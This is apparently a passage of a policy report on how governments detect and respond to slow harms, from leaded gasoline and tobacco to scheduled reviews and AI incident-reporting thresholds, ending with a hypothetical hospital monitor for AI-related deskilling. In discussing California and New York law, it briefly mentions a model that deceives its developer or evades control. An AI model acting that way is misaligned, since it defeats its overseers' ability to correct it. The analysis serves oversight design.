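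The EPA's proposal to limit lead in gasoline might never have become a rule if the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had not sued. On October 28, 1973, a court gave the agency 30 days to decide whether to regulate, and it issued the rule on December 6. Appeals judges set the rule aside in January 1975, but the full court restored it in March 1976, holding that the law allowed precautions without proof of actual harm.

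Some health officials, as well as the industry, opposed regulating leaded gasoline. Many thought old paint was the real danger to children and worried that a campaign against gasoline would take money and attention away from paint. Bridbord and Hanson think they succeeded partly because colleagues expected them to fail and left them alone. They also avoided relying on Patterson's findings, because these were hard to translate into a limit on lead per gallon and because they feared the rule would be overturned if his work was successfully challenged in court.

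By then most people had forgotten the earlier fight. Kovarik reports that none of the lawyers in the 1974 case knew about the 1920s debate. When Chicago banned leaded gasoline in 1984, *The New York Times* called the law the first of its kind, although the paper had covered New York's ban 60 years before. This was generational amnesia even though a written record existed, because nobody had looked at it.

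### Blood tests and baby teeth

Lead in American gasoline fell by about 50% between 1976 and 1980, and average blood lead fell by 37%, as Annest, Pirkle and colleagues (1983) reported in *Chronological Trend in Blood Levels between 1976 and 1980*. The drop in blood lead remained after they accounted for age, income, region and other differences among those tested, and changes in paint or diet were unlikely to explain it. This was strong evidence that gasoline contributed to blood lead, though the survey did not measure illness.

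Evidence of subtler harm came from children's teeth, which record earlier lead exposure that blood tests mostly miss. Herbert Needleman's team collected baby teeth from about 2,500 schoolchildren and published its best-known results in 1979. After accounting for social class and other factors, the team found that children with more lead in their teeth did worse at school. A scientist working with the industry accused Needleman of manipulating the data, and a law firm representing Ethyl later prompted another investigation. According to Kovarik, both investigations upheld the work.

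Before the phase-down, researchers could not study the effects of very low blood lead in children, because hardly any children had so little. Bridbord and Hanson say virtually every American child had more than 10 μg/dL. If, for example, the first 10 μg/dL lowered a child's IQ by 6 points and each further 10 lowered it by 1, a study comparing children at 15 and 35 μg/dL would show the 2-point difference between them but not the 6.5 points that both groups had lost.

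Later studies could examine those lower levels. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an analysis of 1,333 children that found lower IQs even among those whose blood lead had never exceeded 7.5 μg/dL, with no sign of a safe threshold. The level that officials considered worrying in children fell from 40 μg/dL in the early 1970s to 10 in the 1990s. Officials tightened the standard as conditions improved, which is the opposite of normalization of deviance.

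The EPA lowered its limit on lead in gasoline from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.5 in July 1985 and 0.1 in January 1986. By 1991, Americans' average blood lead was 78% lower than in 1978, according to the CDC. The US banned leaded fuel for road vehicles completely in 1996.

Japan became the first country to ban leaded gasoline completely in 1986, according to Our World in Data. But 117 countries still used it in 2002, when the United Nations started a campaign against it. Leaded gasoline had been on sale somewhere in the world for 98 years when Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in July 2021, as the UN Environment Programme announced in *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021).

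### The case against cigarettes

Lung cancer was rare before 1900. In Britain, cases among men over 45 rose sixfold between 1930 and 1945, according to *Medicine and the Public*. Better diagnosis and car exhaust both seemed possible explanations. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* notes that German studies from 1939 and 1943 had found that most lung cancer patients smoked, but English-speaking researchers rarely cited these studies.

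In 1950, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain published case-control studies of smoking and lung cancer, comparing people who had the disease with similar people who didn't. In the British study, only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it. Smoking was so common that 96% of the men without lung cancer had smoked.

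Illness might affect how patients remember their past, so in 1951 Doll and Hill also asked British doctors about their smoking, and then followed about 40,000 of them to see who died of what. *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States* says that in studies of this kind, smoking 35 cigarettes a day multiplied the risk of dying from lung cancer by 40. It dates scientists' acceptance of the link to 1954.

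Skeptics suggested that some hidden trait might make people both smoke and get cancer. *Cigarette Smoking and Lung Cancer* quotes the best reply, which is that such a trait would have to be at least as strongly linked to cancer as smoking was. Suppose smoking does nothing, and the trait multiplies the risk by *k*. If a share *p*₁ of smokers and a smaller share *p*₀ of non-smokers have it, then

smokers' risk ÷ non-smokers' risk = [1 + *p*₁(*k* − 1)] / [1 + *p*₀(*k* − 1)]

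This ratio can't exceed *p*₁/*p*₀, however large *k* is. The trait could explain a fortyfold risk only if it were at least 40 times as common among heavy smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody had found such a trait.

The tobacco companies responded in January 1954 with a newspaper statement that disputed the proof and promised research. Their public relations adviser, John W. Hill, had persuaded them to fund science instead of shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. The new Tobacco Industry Research Committee publicized skeptics' views and prolonged the controversy. This strategy was harder to answer than a plain denial because real questions always remain to be studied.

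Health authorities may have weakened their own message. *Tobacco and the invention of quitting* points out that the American study of 1950, a government study group in 1956 and the Surgeon General in 1957 all blamed "excessive" smoking. Someone who smoked as much as their friends could easily conclude that the warning didn't apply to them. Australia's health minister accepted the link in 1960 but called smoking a matter for "private decision", according to *Promoting smoking and fighting cancer in Australian migrant newspapers, 1930–60*.

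In 1964, the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Congress required warning labels from 1966 and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from 1971. Governments also raised tobacco taxes and restricted indoor smoking. The case for these restrictions became stronger in 1986, when the Surgeon General concluded that secondhand smoke also causes lung cancer. In 1998, the largest tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years to settle lawsuits. Ireland banned smoking in nearly all indoor workplaces, including pubs, in 2004.

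Americans smoked about 50 cigarettes per adult in 1900, 4,300 in 1963 and 2,300 in 1998. Consumption peaked just before the Surgeon General's 1964 report, but so many measures followed that these figures can't be used to determine how much each one contributed to the decline.

### Where the time went

| Stage in the United States | Lead in gasoline | Cigarettes |
|---|---|---|
| First warning to strong independent evidence | 1922–1965 (43 years) | 1912–1950 (38 years) |
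| Strong evidence to official finding of harm | 1965–1973 (8 years) | 1950–1964 (14 years) |
| Official finding to first major restriction in force | 1973–1976 (3 years) | 1964–1971 (7 years) |
| First major restriction to use falling by about half | 1976–1980 (4 years) | 1971–1998 (27 years) |

The starting dates are the least certain. The 1912 warning was only a suggestion, made by the physician Isaac Adler, whom *Maintaining momentum* credits with first linking cigarettes to lung cancer. The first delay was not due entirely to resistance, because laboratories could not widely measure small amounts of lead until the late 1960s, according to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*.

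Even so, nearly three-quarters of the 58 years in the lead column passed before Patterson's paper. Faster rulemaking could have saved a few years, but continuing the 1926 committee's study with public money might have saved decades. The last stage was also slow for cigarettes, because each smoker has to quit separately, whereas a refinery can change the fuel for thousands of drivers at once.

### What made governments act

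Any good laboratory could measure lead in blood. Blood tests helped link roadside dust to lead exposure in children, and later showed that the EPA's gasoline rule was working. Bridbord and Hanson credit Joel Schwartz, who followed them at the EPA, with using such data to protect the rule from repeal in the 1980s. Needleman's study of lead in teeth appeared six years after the EPA issued the rule, so it can't have prompted the rule, but it did influence later standards. Regulating cigarettes didn't require an equivalent test, because death certificates already recorded lung cancer.

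A clean comparison group mattered more to the science than to the regulation. Researchers studying cigarettes could find non-smokers, even if there were few of them. Lead had contaminated almost everyone alive, so Patterson had to look to the distant past for a baseline. That fixed baseline refuted the argument that present lead levels were natural, but the EPA did not base its rule on it.

The health rule seems to have depended on officials having both the power and the duty to decide. Officials in 1925 had heard serious warnings about leaded gasoline but could not ban it. By 1973 the EPA had the authority, and a court gave it a deadline. Without the lawsuit, the three years between the Clean Air Act and the rule might have become five or ten. The Surgeon General's committee of 1964, by contrast, could judge the evidence but had no power over cigarettes.

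Catalytic converters may have mattered just as much, because they split the industries that had defended lead. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and now needed unleaded fuel for its converters. Converters would eventually have removed most lead from American gasoline without any health rule. But old cars could still use leaded fuel, which made up 40% of sales in 1985, ten years after converters arrived. The health rule cut the lead permitted in that fuel by 91% within a year, making it much less harmful before people replaced their cars. I suspect converters made the phase-out politically possible and the health rule made it much faster. Bridbord and Hanson, who wrote the rule, naturally emphasize its part.

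### Why two successes are a poor guide

I chose two cases in which governments eventually acted, and two cases can't show which of the four causes was necessary. Other slow harms may have had a good marker, a clean comparison group and a responsible agency, and still prompted no action. Some products must also have alarmed people and turned out to be safe, and a rule that would have stopped leaded gasoline in 1925 might have stopped some of those too.

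The harms were also unusually easy to identify. Lead is a single ingredient that refiners could replace, and Kovarik shows that the industry knew about alternatives such as alcohol blends in the 1920s, while telling the public there were none. Blood tests measure lead exposure independently of the patient's opinions. Researchers have no such measure of trust, and their measurements of skill depend partly on which test they choose.

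Smaller effects are also harder to attribute. If students who use AI are 1.2 times as likely to fail an exam, a hidden trait that is only 1.2 times as common among them could explain the difference. Low motivation could easily be that much more common, so the argument that refuted the tobacco industry's skeptics would be of little help.

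## Reviews set by the calendar

The committee that cleared leaded gasoline in 1926 asked for more research but set no date for reconsidering the decision, and strong independent evidence took another 39 years to appear. A scheduled review starts on a set date, whether or not anyone has noticed a harm.

Suppose a city lets its schools use AI software to mark essays. It could schedule a review in several ways:

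- Under a sunset clause, the permission ends in 2030 unless the council renews it.
- Under a mandatory review, the education department must report by 2030, but the permission continues whatever the report contains, and even if nobody writes it.
- Under planned adaptive regulation, the city also starts paying now for yearly tests of students' unaided writing, so that the people deciding in 2030 have evidence to use.

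*Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) defines the last approach as one in which officials commit in advance to re-examine a policy from scratch and someone systematically gathers new facts for the review.

If reviews are due every *T* years and finish *L* years late, a harm that starts just after one review can grow for *T* + *L* years before the next decision. With five-yearly reviews that finish three years late, that is eight years.

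### Who has to do the persuading

Suppose 45 of the council's 100 members like the software, 45 want it gone and 10 abstain, while any decision needs 51 votes. Neither side can pass anything, so the outcome depends on what happens by default:

| Present rule | If the council does nothing | Who must persuade it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission with no end date | Schools keep the software | People worried about harm |
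| Permission with a sunset | Schools lose the software | People who want it |
| Ban with no end date | The ban stays | People who want the software |
| Ban with a sunset | The ban ends | People worried about harm |

A sunset therefore protects people from a slow harm when it applies to a permission, but can expose them to one when it applies to a restriction. It can also make a successful restriction harder to defend. If the limits on lead in gasoline had expired in 1990, their supporters would have had to argue for renewal from a harm that was already disappearing because of the limits.

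An expiry date on a permission works only if people needed permission in the first place, so it has no effect on a product that a company can sell without asking anyone.

### Texas agencies since 1977

Texas has one of the longest records of sunset reviews. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, a 12-member legislative body, reviewed more than 150 agencies every 12 years, according to its 2008 guide. Most agencies under review close automatically unless the legislature passes a law to keep them, so each must show that it is still needed.

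The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. Legislators abolished 42 agencies and programs outright and another 54 whose work they transferred or merged, or about 16 abolitions for every 100 reviews. Since 2001, 80% of the commission's recommendations to the legislature have become law.

These are the commission's own figures, and the 80% is less impressive than it looks because a body of legislators can judge what their colleagues will accept, and an order to collect better data counts as much as a proposal to close an agency. Abolishing an agency can also change little. In 2025 legislators ended the Texas Lottery Commission by declining to pass its renewal bill, but moved the lottery to another department.

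The threat of closure isn't always believable either. When the Department of Transportation's renewal bill failed in 2009, legislators had to hold a special session to keep the department going, according to the Texas Comptroller. Scheduling a review also doesn't ensure that reviewers look hard at old rules. Texas's alcohol laws remained largely unchanged from 1935 until a review in 2018–19 led to an overhaul, four decades after the review commission began work.

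Texas also uses these reviews to remove restrictions. Over two legislative sessions, the reviews ended 68 types of license, registration and permit in fields the commission considered low-risk, such as training guard dogs. That may well have been right, but without licensing, nobody keeps a list of guard dog trainers, so a later reviewer would find it hard to tell whether standards had fallen.

### The surveillance power that lapsed

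Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. Americans who communicate with those foreigners can have their messages collected too. Congress enacted the section in 2008 with an expiry date, and set a new one at every renewal:

| Date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Moved the expiry date, leaving the rules essentially unchanged |
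| January 2018 | Renewed the power and limited some FBI searches of the data |
| December 2023 | Extended it for a few months |
| April 2024 | Renewed it for two years and rewrote many of the rules |

Two of the four renewals of Section 702 brought substantial changes. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) notes that Congress has generally used renewals to amend the section. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026) counts 56 changes in 2024.

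The 2024 law banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target and tightened supervision of FBI searches, but it also allowed collection about drug trafficking and widened the range of companies that must help the agencies. It required the FBI to audit every search that used an American's name or other identifying term, but this safeguard was to end after two years, or when the attorney general certified that the bureau had its own auditing process.

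In April 2026, lawmakers who wanted the FBI to get a warrant before looking at Americans' information opposed a long renewal of Section 702, a surveillance authority. They won a ten-day extension, according to *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for the warrant rule. Another extension lasted into June. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, and Democrats opposed extending the authority, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* (2026). Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported that a short extension failed in the House on June 11.

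Section 702 lapsed on June 12, but collection didn't stop. *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they expire, and the surveillance court reportedly approved another year in March. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the agencies can continue until March 17, 2027. After that, they would generally need a separate order for each target. In November, the top Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing to renew the power before the new Congress, while Senator Ron Wyden and other critics opposed renewal without major reforms.

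An expiry date can force legislators to decide without making them consider the evidence. The sunset gave critics far more influence than they would have had over a permanent law, but the power lapsed after a quarrel over a nominee, not because a review had found that it did more harm than good.

### Air-quality reviews that nobody is demanding

Since 1980, the Clean Air Act has required the EPA to review its health standards for six common air pollutants at least every five years. Nothing lapses if it doesn't. By April 2026 five of the six reviews were overdue, according to Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026), a law firm's summary:

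| Pollutant | Current standard set | Last review completed | Next review was due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 1971 | 2011 | 2016 |
| Lead | 2008 | 2016 | 2021 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 2010 | 2018 | 2023 |
| Sulfur dioxide | 2010 | 2019 | 2024 |
| Ozone | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |

The EPA has long been late in meeting Clean Air Act deadlines. In *Clean Air Act*, the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, examined 338 of the act's requirements that had deadlines before April 2005. The EPA had completed 256 of them late, including 94 more than two years late. That count covers many duties besides the five-yearly reviews, but McCray and colleagues found that several of those reviews began only after lawsuits.

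Nobody was suing over the five overdue reviews in April 2026. Jenner & Block says this is because environmental groups would rather keep the current standards than force a review whose outcome they expect to dislike. A mandatory review enforced by lawsuits therefore depends on someone wanting the result.

The sixth pollutant, fine particles or soot, shows what a scheduled review can achieve. Congress gave the EPA more research money than it had requested, and the National Academy of Sciences guided a ten-year program aimed at the coming reviews. Earlier, GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) had found that the EPA was not systematically matching its research to the open questions about each pollutant. Regulators started with visible smoke, then turned to particles under 10 micrometers across and later to those under 2.5, as studies showed that smaller particles were more dangerous.

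In 2024 the EPA tightened the standard for fine particles to 9 micrograms per cubic meter. Under new leadership, it then asked a court to strike down its own rule, but the court refused in June 2026 (Daly, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*, 2026). In July another court gave the agency until February 6, 2027 to identify the areas that violate the standard (Center for Biological Diversity, *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*, 2026).

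A bill in Congress would lengthen the review cycle from five years to ten. A House committee approved it by 27 votes to 23 in January 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Carter’s CLEAR Act advances to full House for action* (2026). McCray and colleagues thought a longer cycle might be adequate, given the pace of the science. A review finished in ten years is better than one promised in five and finished in fifteen, but a longer deadline doesn't by itself make an agency more likely to finish on time.

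### How often reviews lead to change

Few studies have counted what reviews achieve. McCray's team collected 32 American initiatives to re-examine existing rules, nearly all of them federal regulations, and checked whether each initiative had been carried out and had changed anything important. More than half failed that test. Six of the 32 were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the team could not confirm that officials had kept any of them.

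Some of the other agencies changed rules without gathering evidence about their effects, while others gathered evidence but did not change any rules. The highway safety agency, for instance, published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used the studies to adjust a rule.

Only five programs, or 16%, both gathered new evidence and used it to revise policy. They covered air pollutants, aircraft safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition. The sample was informal, so the 16% is only a rough guide. It also counts programs rather than individual reviews. One of the five, aircraft safety, relies on accident investigations instead of a schedule, so it can miss a gradual change such as the growth of MCAS until a plane crashes.

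In all five schemes, the people who assessed the evidence were separate from those who decided what to do about it. Where the team describes how a scheme arose, outsiders such as Congress had usually imposed it. Agencies had understandable reasons to resist. Re-examining old rules takes money from writing new ones, frequent changes make an agency look weak, and companies may resent complying with a rule that could soon disappear.

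### Common failures and their repairs

Scheduled reviews fail most obviously when renewal becomes routine, since legislators can just move the date, as Congress did with Section 702 in 2012. Starting each review from scratch makes routine renewal harder, because supporters must justify the policy again instead of pointing to the last vote. Reviewers also need their own money. Panels of scientists once updated nutrition standards about every five years, but after their core funding ended in 1995, they could do so only when they found sponsors. For new drugs, the Institute of Medicine proposed a review after five years on the market and a public-private body to pay for the studies.

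An approaching expiry also gives every side an occasion to lobby. During the April 2026 debate, one congressman feared there would be "blood on our hands" if Section 702 lapsed, according to Fox News' *FISA showdown*. With hours left, whoever can describe the most frightening consequence has an advantage. It helps to publish an independent assessment well before the vote. The 2024 law required the Justice Department's inspector general to report on FBI searches within 545 days, about six months before the power was due to expire. Supporters and critics still couldn't agree on what the numbers showed, according to CyberScoop. Legislators could reduce such disputes by choosing, at each renewal, the measures they will use at the next.

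People also find it hard to plan around a law that may expire. When Section 702 lapsed, some commentators thought communications companies might refuse to cooperate for fear of being sued. The transition rules kept existing orders and the companies' legal protection in force, but they also weakened the deadline by giving Congress nine more months in which little would visibly change. Scheduling the vote a year before the law expires would give companies notice without weakening the deadline.

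A review can also move the baseline. Suppose students' unaided writing scores fall by 1 point a year, and the city has promised to act on a loss of 6 points:

| Time between reviews | Loss since the previous review | City acts if it uses the previous review | City acts if it uses the original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 point | Never | Year 6 |
| 5 years | 5 points | Never | Year 10 |
| 10 years | 10 points | Year 10 | Year 10 |

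If reviewers compare only with the previous review, meeting more often makes a gradual decline harder to see. They will notice it sooner through frequent reviews if they compare against a fixed baseline. Every report should therefore show the original figure beside the latest one.

### Scheduled reviews of AI

The European Union's AI Act sets an unusually full timetable for its own review. Article 112, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses. By August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must report on whether to add whole new areas of high-risk use, extend the transparency rules or strengthen supervision. It must also review the entire act by August 2029 and every four years after that.

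These are mandatory reviews, so the act continues unchanged if the Commission is late or legislators ignore it. For rules that restrict AI, this default is safer than a sunset, which would end the protections. The drawback is that a practice the act permits also stays legal until enough legislators vote to change the act.

Legislators have amended the act ahead of the main reviews. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law meant to simplify the rules, took effect on July 27, 2026. It also added two paragraphs to the article on prohibited practices, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

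Delaying a duty can leave a review with little to examine. In its November 2025 omnibus, the Commission proposed postponing the duties for some high-risk systems until as late as December 2027 and for others until August 2028. On that timetable, the reports due in August 2028 would cover at most eight months of experience with those duties. The review period could instead start when a duty takes effect, but a harm already growing would then have longer to grow.

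Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also commit to scheduled reviews, reassessing their own safety frameworks at least every 12 months. This is frequent enough to keep up with new models, but the company both assesses the evidence and decides what to change. It can also revise the framework it will judge itself against the next year. If it published each year's results against both the first version and the current one, outsiders could see how far the standard had moved.

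Article 112 requires the EU's AI Office to develop a method for evaluating risk, which is a first step toward gathering evidence. But it provides no research funding and no baseline figures for skills, trust or human control. The Commission could still choose a few such measures now and publish the first results in 2027, so that reviewers in 2029 and 2033 could compare against the same baseline.

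## Thresholds for slow harms in AI policy

Between scheduled reviews, governments will learn about harm from AI partly through the incidents companies must report, so whether they find out about a slow harm depends on how the law defines an incident.

California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines "serious incident" and "systemic risk".

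| Legal term | Deciding words | Slow loss of skill | Slow loss of trust | Slow loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident (California, New York) | "arising from a single incident" | No | No | No, unless a model escapes control or deceives its developer |
| Serious incident (EU) | "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Systemic risk (EU) | "the society as a whole" | Possibly | Yes | Yes |

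### What counts as an incident

California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must also help make a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Suppose doctors at 100 hospitals lost skill by relying on AI, and two extra patients died at each hospital over five years. The 200 deaths would be four times the threshold, but they would not be a single incident or involve any of those actions by the model.

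The phrase "evading the control" of a developer or user doesn't describe a company that gradually stops supervising an agent, because the company gave up control voluntarily. Both laws do cover a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even before anyone is hurt. Legislators could therefore have written a similar early trigger for slow harms.

California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only those that determine which models and developers the law covers. New York gives its new AI office more discretion. From 2028, the office must publish an annual report with any information it considers relevant to the safety of these models, and it can recommend any change to the law. The office could therefore publish measures of slow harm without new legislation.

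The EU's definition of a serious incident is wider because it includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a system that wrongly rates a patient as low risk, so that a doctor misses an illness. But if the system is switched off for maintenance and a doctor who has relied on it for three years misses the same illness, nothing has malfunctioned, so the provider probably has nothing to report. The guidance counts "significant drops in accuracy" as incidents or malfunctions, but this covers only the accuracy of the system.

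The guidance also leaves out harm due to "unexpected errors by the system-users", though a regulator could argue that relying too much on a good tool is foreseeable. Even then, AI medical devices are largely exempt from this reporting duty. They fall under separate rules, whose definition of an incident includes "any undesirable side-effect", a phrase that might fit deskilling better than anything in the AI Act.

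A similar problem arises with loss of trust. The guidance recognizes the functioning of democratic institutions as a collective interest, but a company must report harm to that interest only if the harm also qualifies as a serious incident.

The Commission could still widen its guidance, which Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, listed as a draft in August 2026. The postponed rules for high-risk systems won't apply before December 2027. The Commission wants to align its reporting with that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, whose definition of an AI incident includes a "series of events". According to techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*, the OECD also recognizes long-lasting AI disasters. Adopting the "series of events" wording would let a provider report a pattern, although someone would still have to show that AI had caused it.

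### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Systemic risk is the broadest of the three terms. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Recital 110* mentions effects on democratic processes and the spread of false content, and says that the risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. But the definition covers only risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, so it would exclude an ordinary program that reads X-rays, however much its users came to depend on it.

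The law also doesn't set a level of systemic risk at which a developer must act. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers that sign up write their own criteria for whether a risk is acceptable. They must consider a wide range of risks, including those to public health and fundamental rights, but four get particular attention, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), an example written for a hypothetical developer, lists the four as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Manipulation could include some slow damage to trust, but loss of skill isn't on the list.

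The code's reporting forms would suit slow harms fairly well. Developers can give approximate start and end dates for an incident, and must include any related patterns they have found, such as combined data on near misses. But they have no duty to report until a serious incident has happened.

Capability thresholds have a more basic limitation for slow harms, because they measure what a model can do rather than how much people depend on it. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon gives the same result whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. Dependence can grow greatly as more people use the model, even if the model doesn't change.

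Developers can also move their thresholds. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let a large developer make a material change to its safety framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its own framework, but the developer can avoid the fine by weakening the framework beforehand.

Anthropic's safety policy once committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors pressed ahead. In the same article, Chris Painter of METR worried that without clear tripwires, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

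Kaplan's argument has some force, since a careful company that stops may let a careless one take the lead. But the argument only concerns what a company should do after crossing a threshold, and gives no reason to remove the threshold. A company that won't promise to pause could still promise that crossing a fixed threshold will lead to an outside investigation and a public report.

### Proposals to count gradual effects

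In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) of the University of Copenhagen searched the technical documents for seven families of AI models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude. They found that slow harms such as deskilling and addiction received much less attention than hate speech or cyberattacks. They also searched about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found only ten on threats to cognition or mental health. None of the conference papers they examined concerned deskilling.

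The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it would have missed work that used other words. Medical and education journals also publish some of the best research on deskilling. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for the neglect, including weak commercial incentives and the greater difficulty of testing for harms that don't appear in any one answer.

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) focus on the difficulty of catching harms that build up across individually acceptable outputs. For example, a chatbot might give a lonely user a hundred acceptable replies that together discourage the user from seeking other opinions. Li, Jiang and Liu want companies that sell AI for regular personal advice to disclose how long they followed users in safety studies, and to let users report a pattern without picking out one bad sentence.

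The evidence of harm from such use is still mixed. In a four-week trial that Li and colleagues cite, the type of chatbot and conversation that researchers assigned had no significant effect on outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have been struggling already. Looking for patterns requires access to private conversations, so Li and colleagues recommend strict limits on what companies collect and keep.

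The most concrete proposal comes from medicine. In *Clinical artificial intelligence as a cognitive intervention*, Angioni and Di Bello (2026) propose that hospitals report harmful changes in how clinicians think, which they call cognitive adverse events, even when the AI was right. For example, a doctor might consider reflux, anxiety and a heart problem in a patient with unusual chest pain, then postpone the heart test after reading an AI summary that concentrates on reflux and anxiety.

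One proposed scale for AI's effects on doctors has four levels of severity. The mildest is a distortion that the doctor quickly notices and corrects. The most severe is dependence across a whole team. Its signs include a lasting drop in doctors' ability to list possible diagnoses unaided, or a rise in unverified decisions. The suggested responses at that level include retraining and restrictions on the AI's use.

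To detect such changes, Angioni and Di Bello suggest that the software should sometimes withhold its answer until the doctor has entered an opinion. Some of these checks would be random, giving the hospital a fair sample of ordinary work. Doctors could skip a check in an emergency. The proposal is conceptual, and its indicators still need testing. It sets no numerical limits, so a hospital would have to decide how large a drop should count.

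### An illustrative trigger for a hospital

A hypothetical example, with invented numbers, shows what a complete trigger might look like. A hospital takes 40,000 emergency X-rays a year, about 8,000 of which show a fracture, and is about to install software that marks suspected fractures.

| Part of the trigger | Rule |
|---|---|
| Indicator | The share of fractures that doctors find before seeing the software's marks. On a random 10% of X-rays, the software hides its marks until the doctor has recorded a reading. Two outside radiologists then decide whether there was a fracture, without knowing the date or the doctor's answer. |
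| Fixed baseline | 90%, measured the same way on 2,000 fractures in the six months before the hospital turns the software on |
| Limit on total loss | 5 percentage points, so the limit is reached if the average for the latest 12 months falls below 85% |
| Chart rule | A CUSUM designed to detect a fall from 90% to 87%, which signals when its total passes 4 |
| Review date | March 1, 2029, and every two years after that, whether or not the chart has signaled |
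| Response to a chart signal | The hospital investigates and publishes its findings within 60 days |
| Response to reaching the limit | The software hides its marks on every X-ray until the doctor has recorded a reading. This continues until doctors have found at least 88% of fractures unaided for 12 months. |
| Who may change the baseline | Only the regional health authority, after publishing its reasons. The original 90% stays on every report. |

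The random sample contains about 800 fractures a year. Each fracture a doctor misses adds 0.262 to the CUSUM chart's total, and each one a doctor finds subtracts 0.034. If the share of fractures doctors find suddenly fell by 3 percentage points, the chart would signal after about 680 fractures, or ten months. If the share fell by 1 point a year, the chart would signal after roughly three years, and the hospital would reach the limit in about the sixth. A rule that compared each year only with the previous one would never reach the limit, because each comparison would show a loss of just 1 point.

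No patient has to go without the software, because its marks appear as soon as the doctor has recorded a reading. The indicator also covers new doctors who never learned to read X-rays without help, because the baseline is set for the hospital rather than for each doctor.

### False alarms, gaming and cost

If nothing changed, the chart would give a false alarm about once in 13,000 fractures, or every 16 years. That seems tolerable for one program, but a hospital with ten similar programs would get a false alarm about every 19 months, and 200 hospitals with one program each would get about 12 a year in total. The baseline is also uncertain. If the doctors' true starting rate was 89%, a single program would get a false alarm about every four years. This is why a chart signal leads only to an investigation, while the restriction depends on the larger loss.

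Doctors could protect their score by calling every doubtful X-ray a fracture. The hospital should also track how often they report a fracture on the 3,200 sampled X-rays a year that have none. A rise of, say, 2 percentage points in that rate could prompt the same investigation. An outside body should control the random selection so that the hospital can't leave out difficult cases.

Doctors may also concentrate harder when the software prompts them for their opinion. The comparison is still fair because they recorded the baseline readings in the same way, but it measures what doctors can do when prompted rather than what they usually do. They could keep their skill and still stop checking the software's marks. To detect that, the hospital would need to plant a few harmless errors in old X-rays.

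If each outside radiologist spends two minutes on an X-ray, checking the sample takes about 270 hours a year, and setting the baseline takes about 670 hours. This is a modest amount of time for a large hospital. A hospital a tenth of the size would collect only 80 fractures a year in a 10% sample, so it would wait more than eight years for enough cases to detect a sudden 3-point loss. Small hospitals would have to check a larger share of their X-rays or combine their results, which could hide a problem at one of them.

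### Unclear causes and the right to rely on a tool

A fall in the indicator wouldn't prove that the software was responsible. The hospital might have hired less experienced doctors, or the emergency department might have become busier. If the software doesn't read chest X-rays, the hospital could use them as a comparison. Staffing or workload would be a likelier explanation if doctors also began missing more cases of pneumonia, and the software would be a likelier one if only missed fractures increased.

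The hospital can act before it knows the cause. Practice at reading without AI would help doctors whether they had lost skill through using it or had never learned properly. Banning the software would need much stronger evidence about the cause, because a ban would take away a benefit from patients and might not fix the problem.

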